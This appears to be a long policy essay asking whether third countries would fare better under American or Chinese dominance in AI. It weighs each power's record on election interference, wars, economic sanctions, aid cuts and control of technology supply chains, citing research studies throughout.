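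In *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, Levin finds that interference raised the preferred side's share of the vote by about 3 percent on average, enough to decide a close election. In Yugoslavia in 2000, Vojislav Kostunica won outright with 51.7 percent after Washington publicly promised to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milosevic lost power. Levin estimates that without American help Kostunica would have been about level with Milosevic, who might then have stolen the election. Many Yugoslavs were glad to be rid of Milosevic, so people in the target country can welcome the result of even clear interference. Levin (2025), in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, extended the data to 2014 and added 37.4 percent more cases.

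Nobody has made a list of this kind for China. Levin left China out because evidence on covert Chinese interference is missing. Much of what is known about Soviet operations comes from notes that a KGB archivist, Vasili Mitrokhin, made over 12 years and smuggled to the West, and no Chinese archivist has done the same. American operations are easier to count because Congress investigated them and the government later released many of the files. Part of the difference between the two countries' records is therefore due to how open each country has been.

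China has interfered in other countries. Under Mao Zedong it armed communist rebels in Burma and supported the Khmer Rouge, who went on to kill well over a million Cambodians. In 2025 a Canadian public inquiry named China as the most active foreign power interfering in Canada's democratic institutions. But China is unlikely to have matched O'Rourke's 64 cases without anybody noticing.

### China's wars and its borders

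China did most of its fighting in the first thirty years of communist rule, nearly all of it on or near its own borders. It took Tibet by force in 1950 and 1951. In October 1950 it sent troops into Korea after North Korea had invaded the South and an American-led force had pushed the invaders back towards the Chinese border. It shelled islands that Taiwan controlled in 1954 and 1958, defeated India in a short war in 1962, and clashed with the Soviet Union in 1969. In 1974 it drove South Vietnamese forces out of the western Paracel Islands.

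China invaded Vietnam in February 1979, just after Vietnam had overthrown the Khmer Rouge, and withdrew after about a month. Border skirmishes continued for years. In 1988 the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese at a reef in the Spratly Islands, and China has not fought a war since.

In *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2008), MIT political scientist M. Taylor Fravel examined all 23 of China's territorial disputes since 1949, excluding those over purely maritime zones. China used force in six of them and seized little land that it did not already hold. In a 2005 article, Fravel found that China had settled 17 of the 23, usually accepting less than half of the disputed land. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Mike Pompeo criticized China for not respecting its neighbors’ territorial integrity* (2020) found that China had not reopened any of those settlements.

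These findings are evidence against the idea that China takes whatever territory it can. Many of the neighbours it compromised with were much weaker, and it made eight of its compromises in the 1990s, while its power was growing fast. But the findings don't show that its government is inclined to peace either, since Fravel attributes both the fighting and the compromises to weakness.

China has tended to fight when its position in a dispute was weakening, either because a rival was occupying more of the land or because the local military balance was shifting against it. A country whose position is improving can wait. If this is right, a Chinese AI lead would make an attack on Taiwan less urgent, while an American lead might convince Beijing that it had to act soon or give up the island. People in Taiwan might then face the greatest danger of war if the United States, the country they want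 to win, pulls ahead. This assumes that a more confident China would keep waiting, but it might instead demand surrender, and Taiwan might have to agree.

The compromises mostly came when the party felt insecure at home, as it did after the revolt in Tibet, the failure of the Great Leap Forward and the Tiananmen protests. China gave up land, and in return its neighbours recognised its control of border regions or stopped helping rebels there. Fravel writes that such behaviour is peaceful but that "its source is not necessarily benign". An AI lead could remove that insecurity. A government that can use AI to monitor every village in Xinjiang needs less help from Kazakhstan, and so has less reason to make concessions to it.

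### Taiwan, the South China Sea and critics abroad

China has never settled its disputes over Taiwan, the Paracels and the Spratlys, and its behaviour there has become harsher as its navy has grown. In 2008, Fravel wrote that China had not become more aggressive in its territorial disputes as it became stronger. But in *Things Fall Apart*, a chapter on China's maritime disputes, Fravel (2015) thought that China's successful diplomacy with its neighbours had begun to unravel.

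China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012 and soon began to build artificial islands in the Spratlys, several of them with runways. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of the legal basis for China's claims, and China ignored the ruling. Its coastguard now rams Philippine boats and fires water cannon at them. It has killed very few people this way, but the fishermen it chases off have lost their fishing grounds.

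Taiwan faces more dangerous pressure. China fired missiles into the waters near the island in 1995 and 1996, and over it in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited. Chinese forces have since practised surrounding the island several times, most recently with live fire in December 2025, and their aircraft enter its air-defence zone thousands of times a year. A dataset of wars includes none of these actions. The Tufts project would count many of them if it covered China, because it counts cases in which the United States sent a carrier group as a warning.

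China also pursues its critics abroad. In 2015 Gui Minhai, a Hong Kong publisher with Swedish citizenship, disappeared from his flat in Thailand and was later found to be in Chinese custody. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The Hong Kong police have offered rewards of HK$1 million for activists who live in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. In 2024 a man pleaded guilty in New York to helping run a secret Chinese police station in Manhattan. Many exiles censor themselves because the police question their relatives in China.

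The United States has also seized people abroad. After 2001 the CIA abducted terrorism suspects in several countries and held them in secret prisons or handed them to governments that tortured them. But the United States does not usually pursue foreigners for criticising the president. The people most at risk from Chinese repression abroad are Uyghurs, Tibetans, Hong Kongers and mainland dissidents, and a Kenyan with no ties to China has little reason to fear it today. That could change if AI made it easy to identify everyone, anywhere, who had criticised the Communist Party.

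### Bases, allies and budgets

Unlike China, the United States can fight almost anywhere. By a common estimate, it has about 750 military sites in around 80 countries and territories. China has one acknowledged base abroad, in Djibouti, and its navy uses a port in Cambodia that China paid to expand. The United States has promised to defend the other 31 members of NATO, as well as Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. China's only mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea.

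The United States spent about $997 billion on its armed forces in 2024, or 3.4 percent of its economy. Outside estimates put China's spending at about $314 billion, or 1.7 percent. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7 percent a year, and lower wages mean that each dollar buys more there. China also concentrates its forces near home, so the military balance around Taiwan is much closer than the budgets suggest. Farther away, the United States has a large advantage, with 11 nuclear-powered aircraft carriers to China's three conventionally powered ones.

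Allies and foreign bases can be signs of restraint as well as ambition. Poland and Japan host American troops because they fear other countries, and most allies could ask the Americans to leave. But the same bases allow a president to start a distant war within hours.

### American force in 2025 and 2026

The datasets on American interventions end in 2019, so they omit the events that many foreigners now think of first. In spring 2025 the United States bombed the Houthi movement in Yemen for several weeks, and in June it struck three Iranian nuclear sites. From September it attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it accused of carrying drugs, killing more than a hundred people by the end of the year. In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York for trial.

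A larger war with Iran followed. American and Israeli air strikes at the end of February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Aris (2026) reports in *A world more afraid*, an article for the news service bne IntelliNews, that American and Israeli forces were still active in Iran in the spring and that Iran hit back at American bases across the Gulf. This endangered people in the countries hosting those bases, whose governments had not started the war.

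In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out military force to take Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. A year later he threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that opposed him, then withdrew the threat and said he would not use force. Denmark is a democracy and a founding member of NATO, and its soldiers fought and died beside Americans in Afghanistan. If alliances and shared values protect a country from a dominant United States, Denmark should have been about as safe as any country.

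Trump did back down, and nobody died. But these two years make it harder to treat American interventions as confined to the Cold War or the decade after September 2001. China held large exercises around Taiwan in the same period but fought no war.

### How the ranking depends on what one counts

Death tolls from chatbots and encyclopedias, which people often cite when arguing about this online, may count soldiers in one war and famine victims in the next. Conflict researchers apply fixed rules, but the rules differ. Correlates of War's *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023) counts a conflict as a war between states only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths among combatants within twelve months. This excludes China's 1969 clashes with the Soviet Union and the great majority of American interventions.

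The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) counts both soldiers and civilians killed in combat. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts civilians who die in crossfire or bombing as battle deaths, but not people who die of hunger or disease. It counts deliberate massacres of civilians separately.

These rules matter a great deal for a country like Iraq, where many people died because hospitals and water supplies failed. Lacina and Gleditsch (2005), who introduced the PRIO data in *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat*, warned that total war deaths are much harder to measure than battle deaths. But even battle deaths are uncertain. *First Things First* (Gohdes and Price, 2013) reanalysed the same data and could not establish whether they had risen or fallen since the Second World War. A country responsible for twice as many deaths as another in such data may not be worse, but these errors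 are unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference.

Researchers' estimates of battle deaths come to about 2.1 million for the Vietnam War and 1.25 million for the Korean War. China's other wars were far smaller. *List of Wars*, an online compilation, gives 2,105 deaths for the war with India. *Steps to War Assignment and Instructions*, a university course page with data on interstate wars, gives between 7,001 and 12,040 for the fighting around Taiwan in the 1950s. The invasion of Vietnam in 1979 killed at least 20,000 soldiers or so. Adding these up gives very different rankings, depending on which wars one includes:

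| Battle deaths, all sides, in wars that each country fought | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All since 1945 | roughly 3.5 million | roughly 1.3 million |
| All since 1945, without Korea | more than 2 million | roughly 30,000 |
| Only wars in its own region | a few thousand | roughly 1.3 million |
| Only since 1990 | more than 200,000 | a few dozen |

The Korean War accounts for most of the Chinese total, and it appears in both columns because both countries fought there. Its death toll is a poor measure of guilt because it doesn't distinguish the country that invades from the one that comes to the rescue. North Korea started the war with Soviet and Chinese approval, and without the American intervention South Koreans would probably live under the Kim family today. The table counts none of the Vietnam War deaths toward China's total, although China sent North Vietnam weapons and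 a large number of support troops.

If only wars close to home count, China looks much worse than the United States, whose invasions of the Dominican Republic, Grenada and Panama since 1945 were small wars. This comparison favors the United States because it leaves out civil wars in which Washington armed one side. In Guatemala, the army of a government that Washington had supported killed far more people than American soldiers did anywhere in the region.

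Counting only recent decades reverses the ranking again. The few dozen deaths in China's conflicts come mainly from a 2020 fight in the Himalayas that killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers. *Unrest Assured*, an article in *International Security*, found that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. Most of those years belong to the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, so the figure reflects two very bad decisions more than a steady readiness to start new wars, though the distinction matters little to people living in those countries.

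None of these counts adjusts for what each country was able to do. China could not have invaded Iraq in 2003 even if its leaders had wanted to, because it had no aircraft carriers and no bases in the Gulf. One crude adjustment is to divide each country's count by its military spending. The United States spends about three times as much as China but has used force far more than three times as often since 1990, so its rate is still higher after this adjustment. However, spending is a poor measure of a country's ability to fight overseas, and even an aggressive country will fight no wars across an ocean if it cannot get its army there.

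### Whether restraint lasts once a country is strong

China may have kept the peace only because it was weak, the same objection that the example of America in 1895 raised. Chinese officials had a slogan for patience, "hide your strength, bide your time", associated with Deng Xiaoping.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose someone starts with even odds that China would try to dominate other countries once it could. Suppose also that China had a 60 percent chance of avoiding war since 1979 if it was biding its time with that aim, and a 90 percent chance if it was content with its position. The long peace should then lower the estimate only from 50 to 40 percent. If China had been as strong as the United States throughout, it would have found it much harder to hide such an aim and wait. If that lowered the 60 percent chance to 10 percent, the same peace should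 lower the estimate from 50 to 10 percent.

American history supports the objection. The United States used force farther from home as it became stronger, as Toft and Kushi describe in *The Roots of Washington's Addiction to Military Force*. In *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) compared the Cold War with the period after 1990, using a statistical model that accounts for the effect of earlier interventions on later ones. They found that American interventions became significantly more frequent after the Soviet collapse left the United States as the only superpower.

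That is as close as history comes to an experiment on a hegemon, because the United States kept the same constitution while its main rival disappeared. But it is a single case, and other things changed too, including the number of civil wars and the attacks of 2001, so the loss of a rival may not explain the whole increase. The finding still gives some reason to expect that the United States would intervene more if a lead in AI removed China as a rival in much the same way. It is also a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, unless something particular to the United States explains the result.

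China became more aggressive at sea as it acquired the ships, which also suggests that weakness had held it back. It did not become more aggressive on land, where it could easily overwhelm Mongolia or Laos today but has kept to the borders it agreed with them. Open conquest has become rarer since 1945 and carries heavier consequences, but that does not fully explain China's restraint, since Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine in the same period with an economy roughly a tenth the size of China's. The United States had a much smaller navy than China has now when it took Spain's colonies in 1898, and five years later it helped to split Panama from Colombia. China has therefore been more restrained than its weakness alone would explain, at least outside the places it regards as its own.

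Unlike China, the United States has already held an enormous lead over other countries, and its conduct then is evidence in its favour. Between 1945 and 1949 it alone had nuclear weapons, and it produced perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods. It did not use this advantage to conquer the Soviet Union, though some people urged it to. It gave the Philippines independence in 1946 and later returned West Germany and Japan to their own governments. Since then it has overthrown a number of governments but annexed almost nothing. However, the evidence from the 1940s is nearly eighty years old, and the present government has talked openly about annexing Greenland.

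An AI lead might also make force succeed more often than it did under past leads. Toft told Tufts Now that the strongest states won about nine in ten of their fights in the nineteenth century, but that by 1950 their chances were about even. American presidents kept intervening anyway, and kept attempting covert coups, most of which failed. Autonomous weapons and better intelligence might bring back the old odds. A president who ordered 3.6 interventions a year when many went badly would have little reason to order fewer if nearly all went well, and a Chinese leader who had waited decades for better odds over Taiwan would no longer have that reason to wait.

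## Trade dependence, sanctions and aid

People in third countries are much more likely to feel American or Chinese power through prices, bank transfers and medicine than through an army. A powerful country that needs foreign customers and suppliers has a reason to treat them well, because a quarrel costs it money. But if its partners need it more than it needs them, it can threaten to cut them off.

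### Unequal dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out this logic in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). As American Affairs recounts, he traced how Germany in the 1930s deliberately sought control over the trade of smaller and weaker states. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1 percent of Germany's. A break in trade would have ruined Bulgaria but barely affected Germany, so Bulgaria had to stay on good terms with Germany.

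Hirschman thought trade could make a state stronger in two ways. The "supply effect", as Barry Eichengreen explains in an article for interest.co.nz, is that a state can stockpile resources and shift its buying towards reliable partners, so that others find it harder to pressure. The "influence effect" comes from a state's ability to stop trading. It increases with how much a partner gains from the trade and how long that partner would need to find other buyers or sellers.

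Vietnam is a good example because it trades heavily with both powers. VietNamNet's *Vietnam's trade turnover tops 900 billion USD for first time* gives Vietnam's trade with each in 2025. Vietnam's total trade that year was $930 billion, according to VnExpress' *Vietnam records over $20B in trade surplus for 2025* (2026). China's was $6.35 trillion, based on figures in BOFIT's *China posts strong growth in goods exports and flat import performance* (2026). America's trade in goods was $5.64 trillion, based on figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Annual 2025 Press Highlights* (2026).

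| Vietnam's trade in 2025 | With China | With the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $252 billion | $170 billion |
| Share of Vietnam's trade | 27% | 18% |
| Share of the partner's trade | 4% | 3% |

The United States reports more imports from Vietnam than Vietnam reports exports to the United States, and using the American statistics would raise the last figure to nearly 4 percent. With either set of statistics, Vietnam would lose a far larger share of its trade in a complete break than China or the United States would. But this mostly reflects the size of each country's total trade. The same $252 billion is a larger share of a small total than of a large one, so almost any country looks dependent next to China or the United States.

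Vietnam sold $153.2 billion of goods to the United States, about a third of its exports, and bought $186 billion from China, about two fifths of its imports, according to Báo Chính phủ, the Vietnamese government's news site. Washington can therefore hurt Vietnam by restricting imports from it, and Beijing can do so by restricting exports to it. Vietnamese factories also use Chinese parts in goods that they sell to Americans, so if China stopped sending the parts, Vietnam could lose some of its American sales.

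In *China versus America on global trade*, a study for Australia's Lowy Institute, Rajah and Albayrak (2025) found that 145 of 205 economies traded more with China than with the United States in 2023, and 112 traded more than twice as much. In 2001, more than 80 percent had traded more with the United States. Most of the growth in trade with China came from Chinese exports. Almost 80 percent of economies bought more from China than from the United States, but the United States was still the larger export market for more than half.

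In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) measured how much pressure each country could put on others by threatening to disrupt trade. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), China had outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States had less than the size of its economy would suggest. When one country gained power over another, the two governments met and negotiated more. When relations got worse, countries adjusted their trade to build power before the next dispute. The measure leaves out banking, where the United States is strongest.

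Hirschman criticised his own theory in *Beyond asymmetry*, an article he wrote more than thirty years after the book. He pointed out that a small country pays much closer attention to its one big trading partner than the partner pays to it. Vietnamese officials, for example, follow American tariffs far more closely than most people in Washington follow Vietnam. A small country can sometimes use that attention to win more freedom of action than the trade figures suggest.

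### Weaponized interdependence

Trade shares also don't measure the power that comes from controlling a network. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global systems for moving money and data tend to run through a few hubs, because users tend to join networks that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can spy on the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut someone out (the "chokepoint effect").

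Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. The dollar gives Washington similar power over banks everywhere, since a bank that cannot handle dollars can hardly do international business. Vietnam's banks, for example, would still need dollars if Vietnam stopped selling to America. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid nearly $9 billion to settle American charges that it had moved money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

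China has no financial hub like this, partly because it restricts moving money across its border. Its best chokepoint is in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines. China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply.

Using a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to build a way around it. China has set up its own payments system, and Western governments are funding rare-earth mines. A country that expects to need its chokepoints for decades should therefore use them sparingly, but neither the United States nor China has shown much restraint lately.

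### Economic pressure in practice

Seven recent cases show who got hurt and whether the pressure worked:

| Case | Who was hurt | Did policy change? |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions on Iran after it left the nuclear deal, 2018 | Ordinary Iranians; European firms that had to leave | No, Iran enriched more uranium |
| US chip controls on China, from 2022 | Chinese AI companies; American chip sellers | China sped up its own chipmaking |
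| US tariff threat to Colombia over deportation flights, January 2025 | Almost nobody | Yes, within a day |
| US tariffs on Brazil over the trial of its former president Jair Bolsonaro, 2025 | Brazilian exporters; American coffee drinkers | No, a court convicted him |
| Chinese bans and tariffs on Australia after it called for an inquiry into COVID's origins, 2020 | Winemakers, lobster fishers, barley farmers | No, and China later lifted them |
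| Chinese ban on Lithuania over a Taiwanese office, 2021 | Exporters; foreign firms with Lithuanian suppliers | No, though later leaders wanted to repair relations |
| Chinese rare-earth controls, 2025 | Carmakers in several countries | Yes, Washington made concessions |

Seven cases are too few to prove much, and the list leaves out governments that gave in before any public threat. China's record looks milder mainly because it uses economic pressure over fewer issues. It typically punishes countries over Taiwan, the Dalai Lama, criticism of its human rights record, or weapons near its borders. The United States has used sanctions and tariffs over nuclear weapons, wars, drugs, migration and the decisions of foreign courts. After the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Washington sanctioned several of the court's judges. One, a French citizen,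 described losing the use of bank cards and American online services in Europe.

Trade also restrained China in the Australian case. China put tariffs of up to 218 percent on Australian wine and stopped buying much of the country's coal, but it never restricted iron ore, Australia's most valuable export, because Chinese steel mills could not replace it. Exporters found other buyers for most of the coal and barley, but winemakers, who had little else to sell, lost their largest market for more than three years.

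A Chinese ban on Lithuanian goods did limited damage because Lithuania sold so little to China directly. Beijing therefore pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts, much as Washington presses foreign banks to avoid Iran. China went further in October 2025, announcing that companies abroad would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. It suspended the rule weeks later as part of a truce with the United States. China's rare-earth exports rose 12.9 percent in 2025, Bernama reported, so Beijing could use the threat without giving up the sales for long.

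One advantage of American pressure for foreigners is that it usually rests on a published law that somebody can challenge. Many of the 2025 tariffs lost their legal basis when the Supreme Court ruled against the government in February 2026, though the government brought in new measures under other laws (McKinsey Global Institute, 2026). Under Chinese pressure, Australian exporters whose lobsters rotted at Shanghai airport had no court to go to and often no written order to challenge.

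Tariffs do not always hurt the countries they threaten. Vietnam's exports to the United States were 53 percent higher in January 2026 than a year earlier, according to The Nation Thailand's *Vietnam becomes biggest US trade-surplus partner as exports jump 53%*, because American tariffs on China were even higher than those on Vietnam. But this growth makes Vietnam more dependent on the United States, which wants to buy less from it, and talks over Vietnam's own tariff had stalled.

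### Whether trade buys votes at the United Nations

A powerful country may not need to threaten weaker governments if they adjust their positions in advance. Researchers often test for this using votes at the UN General Assembly, where nearly every country takes a position on the same resolutions.

*International Friends and Enemies* (Kleinman, Liu and Redding, 2021) found that a country that becomes more dependent on a trade partner moves towards it politically, as measured by UN votes, alliances and rivalries. Friendly countries trade more in the first place, so the study used two changes that did not come from the diplomacy between any two countries, China's rise in the world economy and the falling cost of air travel. Flores-Macías and Kreps (2013) found the same pattern for China's trade with Africa and Latin America between 1992 and 2006.

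This probably applies to American trade as well. The United States also gets other governments' attention through aid. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that a developing country's aid from the United States rises by 59 percent when it gets a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Countries take turns in these seats, so need is unlikely to explain the increase. Causal evidence that governments deliberately use trade in this way is still scarce, so *The Geoeconomics of Imports* uses the same rotation to study whether they also steer imports towards countries with a seat.

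Open threats do not always work. In December 2017 Donald Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted against his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital, but 128 countries still voted against it and nine voted with the United States.

The importance of these votes is easy to exaggerate. Most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and many poorer countries voted with China long before they traded much with it. A change in Kenya's vote on Xinjiang would do little harm to Kenyans, but it would hurt Uyghurs because fewer governments would speak up for them.

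### Deaths linked to sanctions

The harm from sanctions may be much greater. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, The Lancet Global Health, 2025) estimated that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the UN caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 368,000 to 761,000. Battles killed about 106,000 people a year over the same period.

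The study compares death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, before, during and after sanctions. It adjusts for lasting differences between countries, worldwide trends such as better medicine, income, war, democracy and girls' schooling. Sanctions were associated with a rise in death rates of about 9 percent among children under five and 2 percent among people aged 60 to 80. Sanctions can kill by cutting a government's revenue, so that it spends less on health, or by leaving a country without the foreign currency to import food and medicine.

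Countries that get sanctioned are often in trouble already, so Rodríguez and colleagues tried several ways to separate cause from coincidence:

- They gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones.
- They checked whether deaths had started to rise unusually before the sanctions and found no sign of it. After economic sanctions began, infant mortality rose by about 6 percent in the first three years and by about 10 percent from the seventh year on.
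- They used how differently a country voted from the United States and Europe at the UN to predict whether it would face sanctions, on the theory that such votes do not themselves kill anyone. This method gave significant results for babies but not for every age group.

None of this fully separates the effects of sanctions from those of bad government. A government may wreck its farms, jail its opponents and attract sanctions in the same few years, and governments that vote against the West may also manage their economies badly. Most of the results held after controlling for trade and economic policy, but no study can control for everything a bad government does. The study also counts deaths only in the sanctioned countries, so if sanctions shortened a war or saved people elsewhere, it would not capture that benefit.

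American sanctions seemed to do most of the damage. When the model included American and European sanctions together, the American ones had a significant effect in six of seven age groups and the European ones in none. UN sanctions had no clear effect either. But in *Beyond national resilience*, a letter that otherwise welcomes the study, Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier research by Gutmann and colleagues found UN sanctions reduced life expectancy more than American ones did. The total of 564,258 also includes European sanctions, so it would be wrong to blame the United States for all of it.

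Critics also have reason for caution because the work was funded by the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank that has long opposed many American sanctions. Rodríguez also directs a non-profit called Oil for Venezuela and has been an expert witness in cases about the country. In an earlier paper, Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs blamed American sanctions for more than 40,000 deaths in Venezuela in 2017 and 2018. Venezuela's economy had been collapsing for years before the sanctions, and Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* found the paper's method unfit for estimating their effects.

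In *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, Rodríguez (2026) disputes a newer paper by some of the critics, who think Venezuelans may have been better off with the sanctions than without them. He argues that this could be true only if Venezuela would have suffered the worst economic collapse ever documented without sanctions. That seems a fair objection to the claim that sanctions helped, but it doesn't establish how many people the sanctions killed.

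Even if the true figure were a quarter of the estimate, it would still exceed the average number of battle deaths. China has no comparable record. Its trade bans, on goods such as wine and lobster, are unlikely to have killed anybody. It also buys most of Iran's oil, which softens the effect of American sanctions on Iranians but helps keep their government in power. However, the study does not cover sanctions imposed by China, and China has never had the financial power that the dollar gives the United States, so its restraint in finance may reflect a lack of means, as its restraint in distant wars does.

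### The end of American aid

The United States has also saved many lives abroad through aid, and its decision in 2025 to cancel most of that aid put many of the same people at risk. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025), a study in The Lancet, estimated that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) prevented about 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. The study projected that ending the agency's funding would cause 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 to 19.7 million.

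Researchers divided 133 countries by how much USAID money they received per person and compared death rates over time, adjusting for income, schooling, water and health care. In the countries that received the most aid, overall mortality was 15 percent lower than the model predicted it would have been without aid, and deaths from HIV/AIDS were 65 percent lower. As a check, the researchers ran the same model on deaths from injuries, which aid should affect much less, and found no significant effect. Their projection assumed that the US government would cancel 83 percent of USAID's programmes in 2025 and all of them from 2026.

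Aaron Brown, who teaches at New York University, argued in Reason magazine that the total is absurdly high. He calculated that if the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, 79 million more people would have died over those years, which is fewer than the study's total for USAID alone. Aid could in principle have saved more people than the fall in the death rate suggests, because the rate might have risen without HIV treatment, and an ageing population pushes it up anyway. Brown's calculation is still a good reason to doubt that one agency did so much.

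Brown's objection to the study's design is stronger. In The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges patently absurd claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*, he argues that anything that grew over those two decades would have seemed to save lives. The main model adjusts for a few periods of crisis rather than for each year separately, so its estimate of aid's effect may include some of the benefit of better medicine. The injury check partly addresses this problem, and Cavalcanti and colleagues report that other ways of handling time gave similar results. They accept that their evidence for a causal effect is strong but not definitive.

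Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur, of the Center for Global Development (2025), took a simpler approach. They estimated that the United States spends about $3,500 per life saved through health aid and $17,800 through food and emergency aid, then divided the fall in each kind of spending by its cost per life. This gave 500,000 to 1 million deaths in 2025, compared with nearly 1.8 million in the Lancet projection for that year. Their figures leave out any help from other donors or local governments, and they call all such estimates guesswork until somebody collects data in the affected countries.

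Dean Karlan, USAID's former chief economist, has since measured how the aid cuts affected deaths among HIV patients in Zambia. NPR's *It's the first study to gauge what actually happened with HIV deaths* (2026) explains that USAID had supported clinics in the south of the country, while another American agency, which the cuts disrupted much less, supported those in the north. By comparing the two, Karlan's team found that deaths among patients in the USAID areas had risen 26 percent about a year after the freeze, or 625 additional deaths. The study covers one disease in part of one country, so it cannot confirm a total death toll in the millions, but it contradicts Secretary of State Marco Rubio's claim that nobody had died because of the cuts.

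The full 14 million deaths are also unlikely, because the projection assumes that aid stays at zero. Kenny and Sandefur thought Congress might preserve most health and emergency funding for 2026, and the United States signed a new aid deal with Zambia in October. But other rich countries are cutting aid too. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* describes a newer projection for all donors, with 9.4 million additional deaths if recent trends continue and 22.6 million in a severe case.

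China never gave aid on this scale and had much less to withdraw, so the American aid cuts don't show that America treats the poor worse than China does. Most of China's money for developing countries has come as loans for roads, ports and power stations. After the American cuts, China pledged $500 million to the World Health Organization over five years, far too little to fill the gap. It has been more generous with trade. In June 2025 it offered to drop its tariffs on goods from nearly every African country, while Washington was raising its own.

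For the nurse in Nairobi, the last two years are better evidence that the United States is unreliable than that it is cruel. Her patients got their HIV drugs from the US government, and then American voters elected a president who stopped paying for them. If a country that dominates AI one day supplies the world's cures and incomes, the people who depend on them will be just as vulnerable to political change in that country.

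### Dependence on foreign AI

A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on a foreign company's AI also depends on that company's government. It faces both dangers that Farrell and Newman describe, since the operator may be able to read what officials type and can switch the service off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, a major Indian oil refiner partly owned by a Russian company, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. The refiner had broken no Indian law, but it had trouble using its email for several days. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court.

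American policy on who may buy AI has shifted from limiting sales to promoting them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced caps on advanced chips for most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Kenya. The Trump administration scrapped the caps in May, before they took effect. In July it ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" export packages, which combine chips, data centres, models and applications, with federal loans to help foreign customers pay. Anthropic calls this "global distribution" and treats it as one of four fronts in the competition with China.

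A country that buys its AI as a package may get better AI sooner, and cheaper finance. But it then depends on one supplier for all of it, which is the position Hirschman warned about. A government that buys its chips, cloud service and models from different countries is harder to threaten, even if the parts work together less smoothly.

A new American rule gives Washington more control over businesses in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, since November 19, 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia, for example, may now need Washington's permission to serve some of its best customers. The rule is aimed at China, but it also hurts the owners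 and workers of such data centres.

Chinese open-weight models are the main hedge against this kind of pressure, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. A ministry in Nairobi can also run one without sending its questions abroad, and having one gives it a better bargaining position with American companies, even if it never uses the model. (Whether such models are safe is a separate problem.)

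The hedge is limited because the ministry still needs chips, and the best ones are American designs. The model will also become outdated, so it protects the ministry only while developers keep publishing new ones. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are already starting to keep their best models to themselves. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad. American controls on China can therefore leave a Kenyan hospital with older software.

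Companies that are behind have a stronger reason to give their models away, because they need to win users from the leader. If China pulled ahead, its companies might start charging for their best work and its government might stop them from publishing it. So the benefit that third countries get from Chinese openness is mostly a reason to prefer China in a close second place rather than in the lead.

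Expertise is another source of dependence. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed about two million AI papers to see which countries work together and cite each other more than chance would predict. The United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17. But many developing countries had been moving closer to China alone, while countries such as France, Canada and Japan had been moving closer to both. The papers go up to 2021, before the current boom, and co-writing a paper is a weak form of dependence. Still, France and Japan will find it easier to switch suppliers than a country whose engineers have worked with only one side.

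### If the leader no longer needs other countries

Trade restrains a powerful country only while it wants something from other countries. China spared Australian iron ore from its trade restrictions because Chinese steel mills needed it. If AI and robots could do the work of foreign factories, the leading country could make most of what it now imports and would lose little by quarrelling with its former suppliers.

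In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about governments and their own citizens. Rulers of some oil states neglect their people because their money comes from oil rather than from workers, and Drago and Laine fear that AI could have the same effect everywhere. Foreigners would be worse off than citizens because they have no vote.

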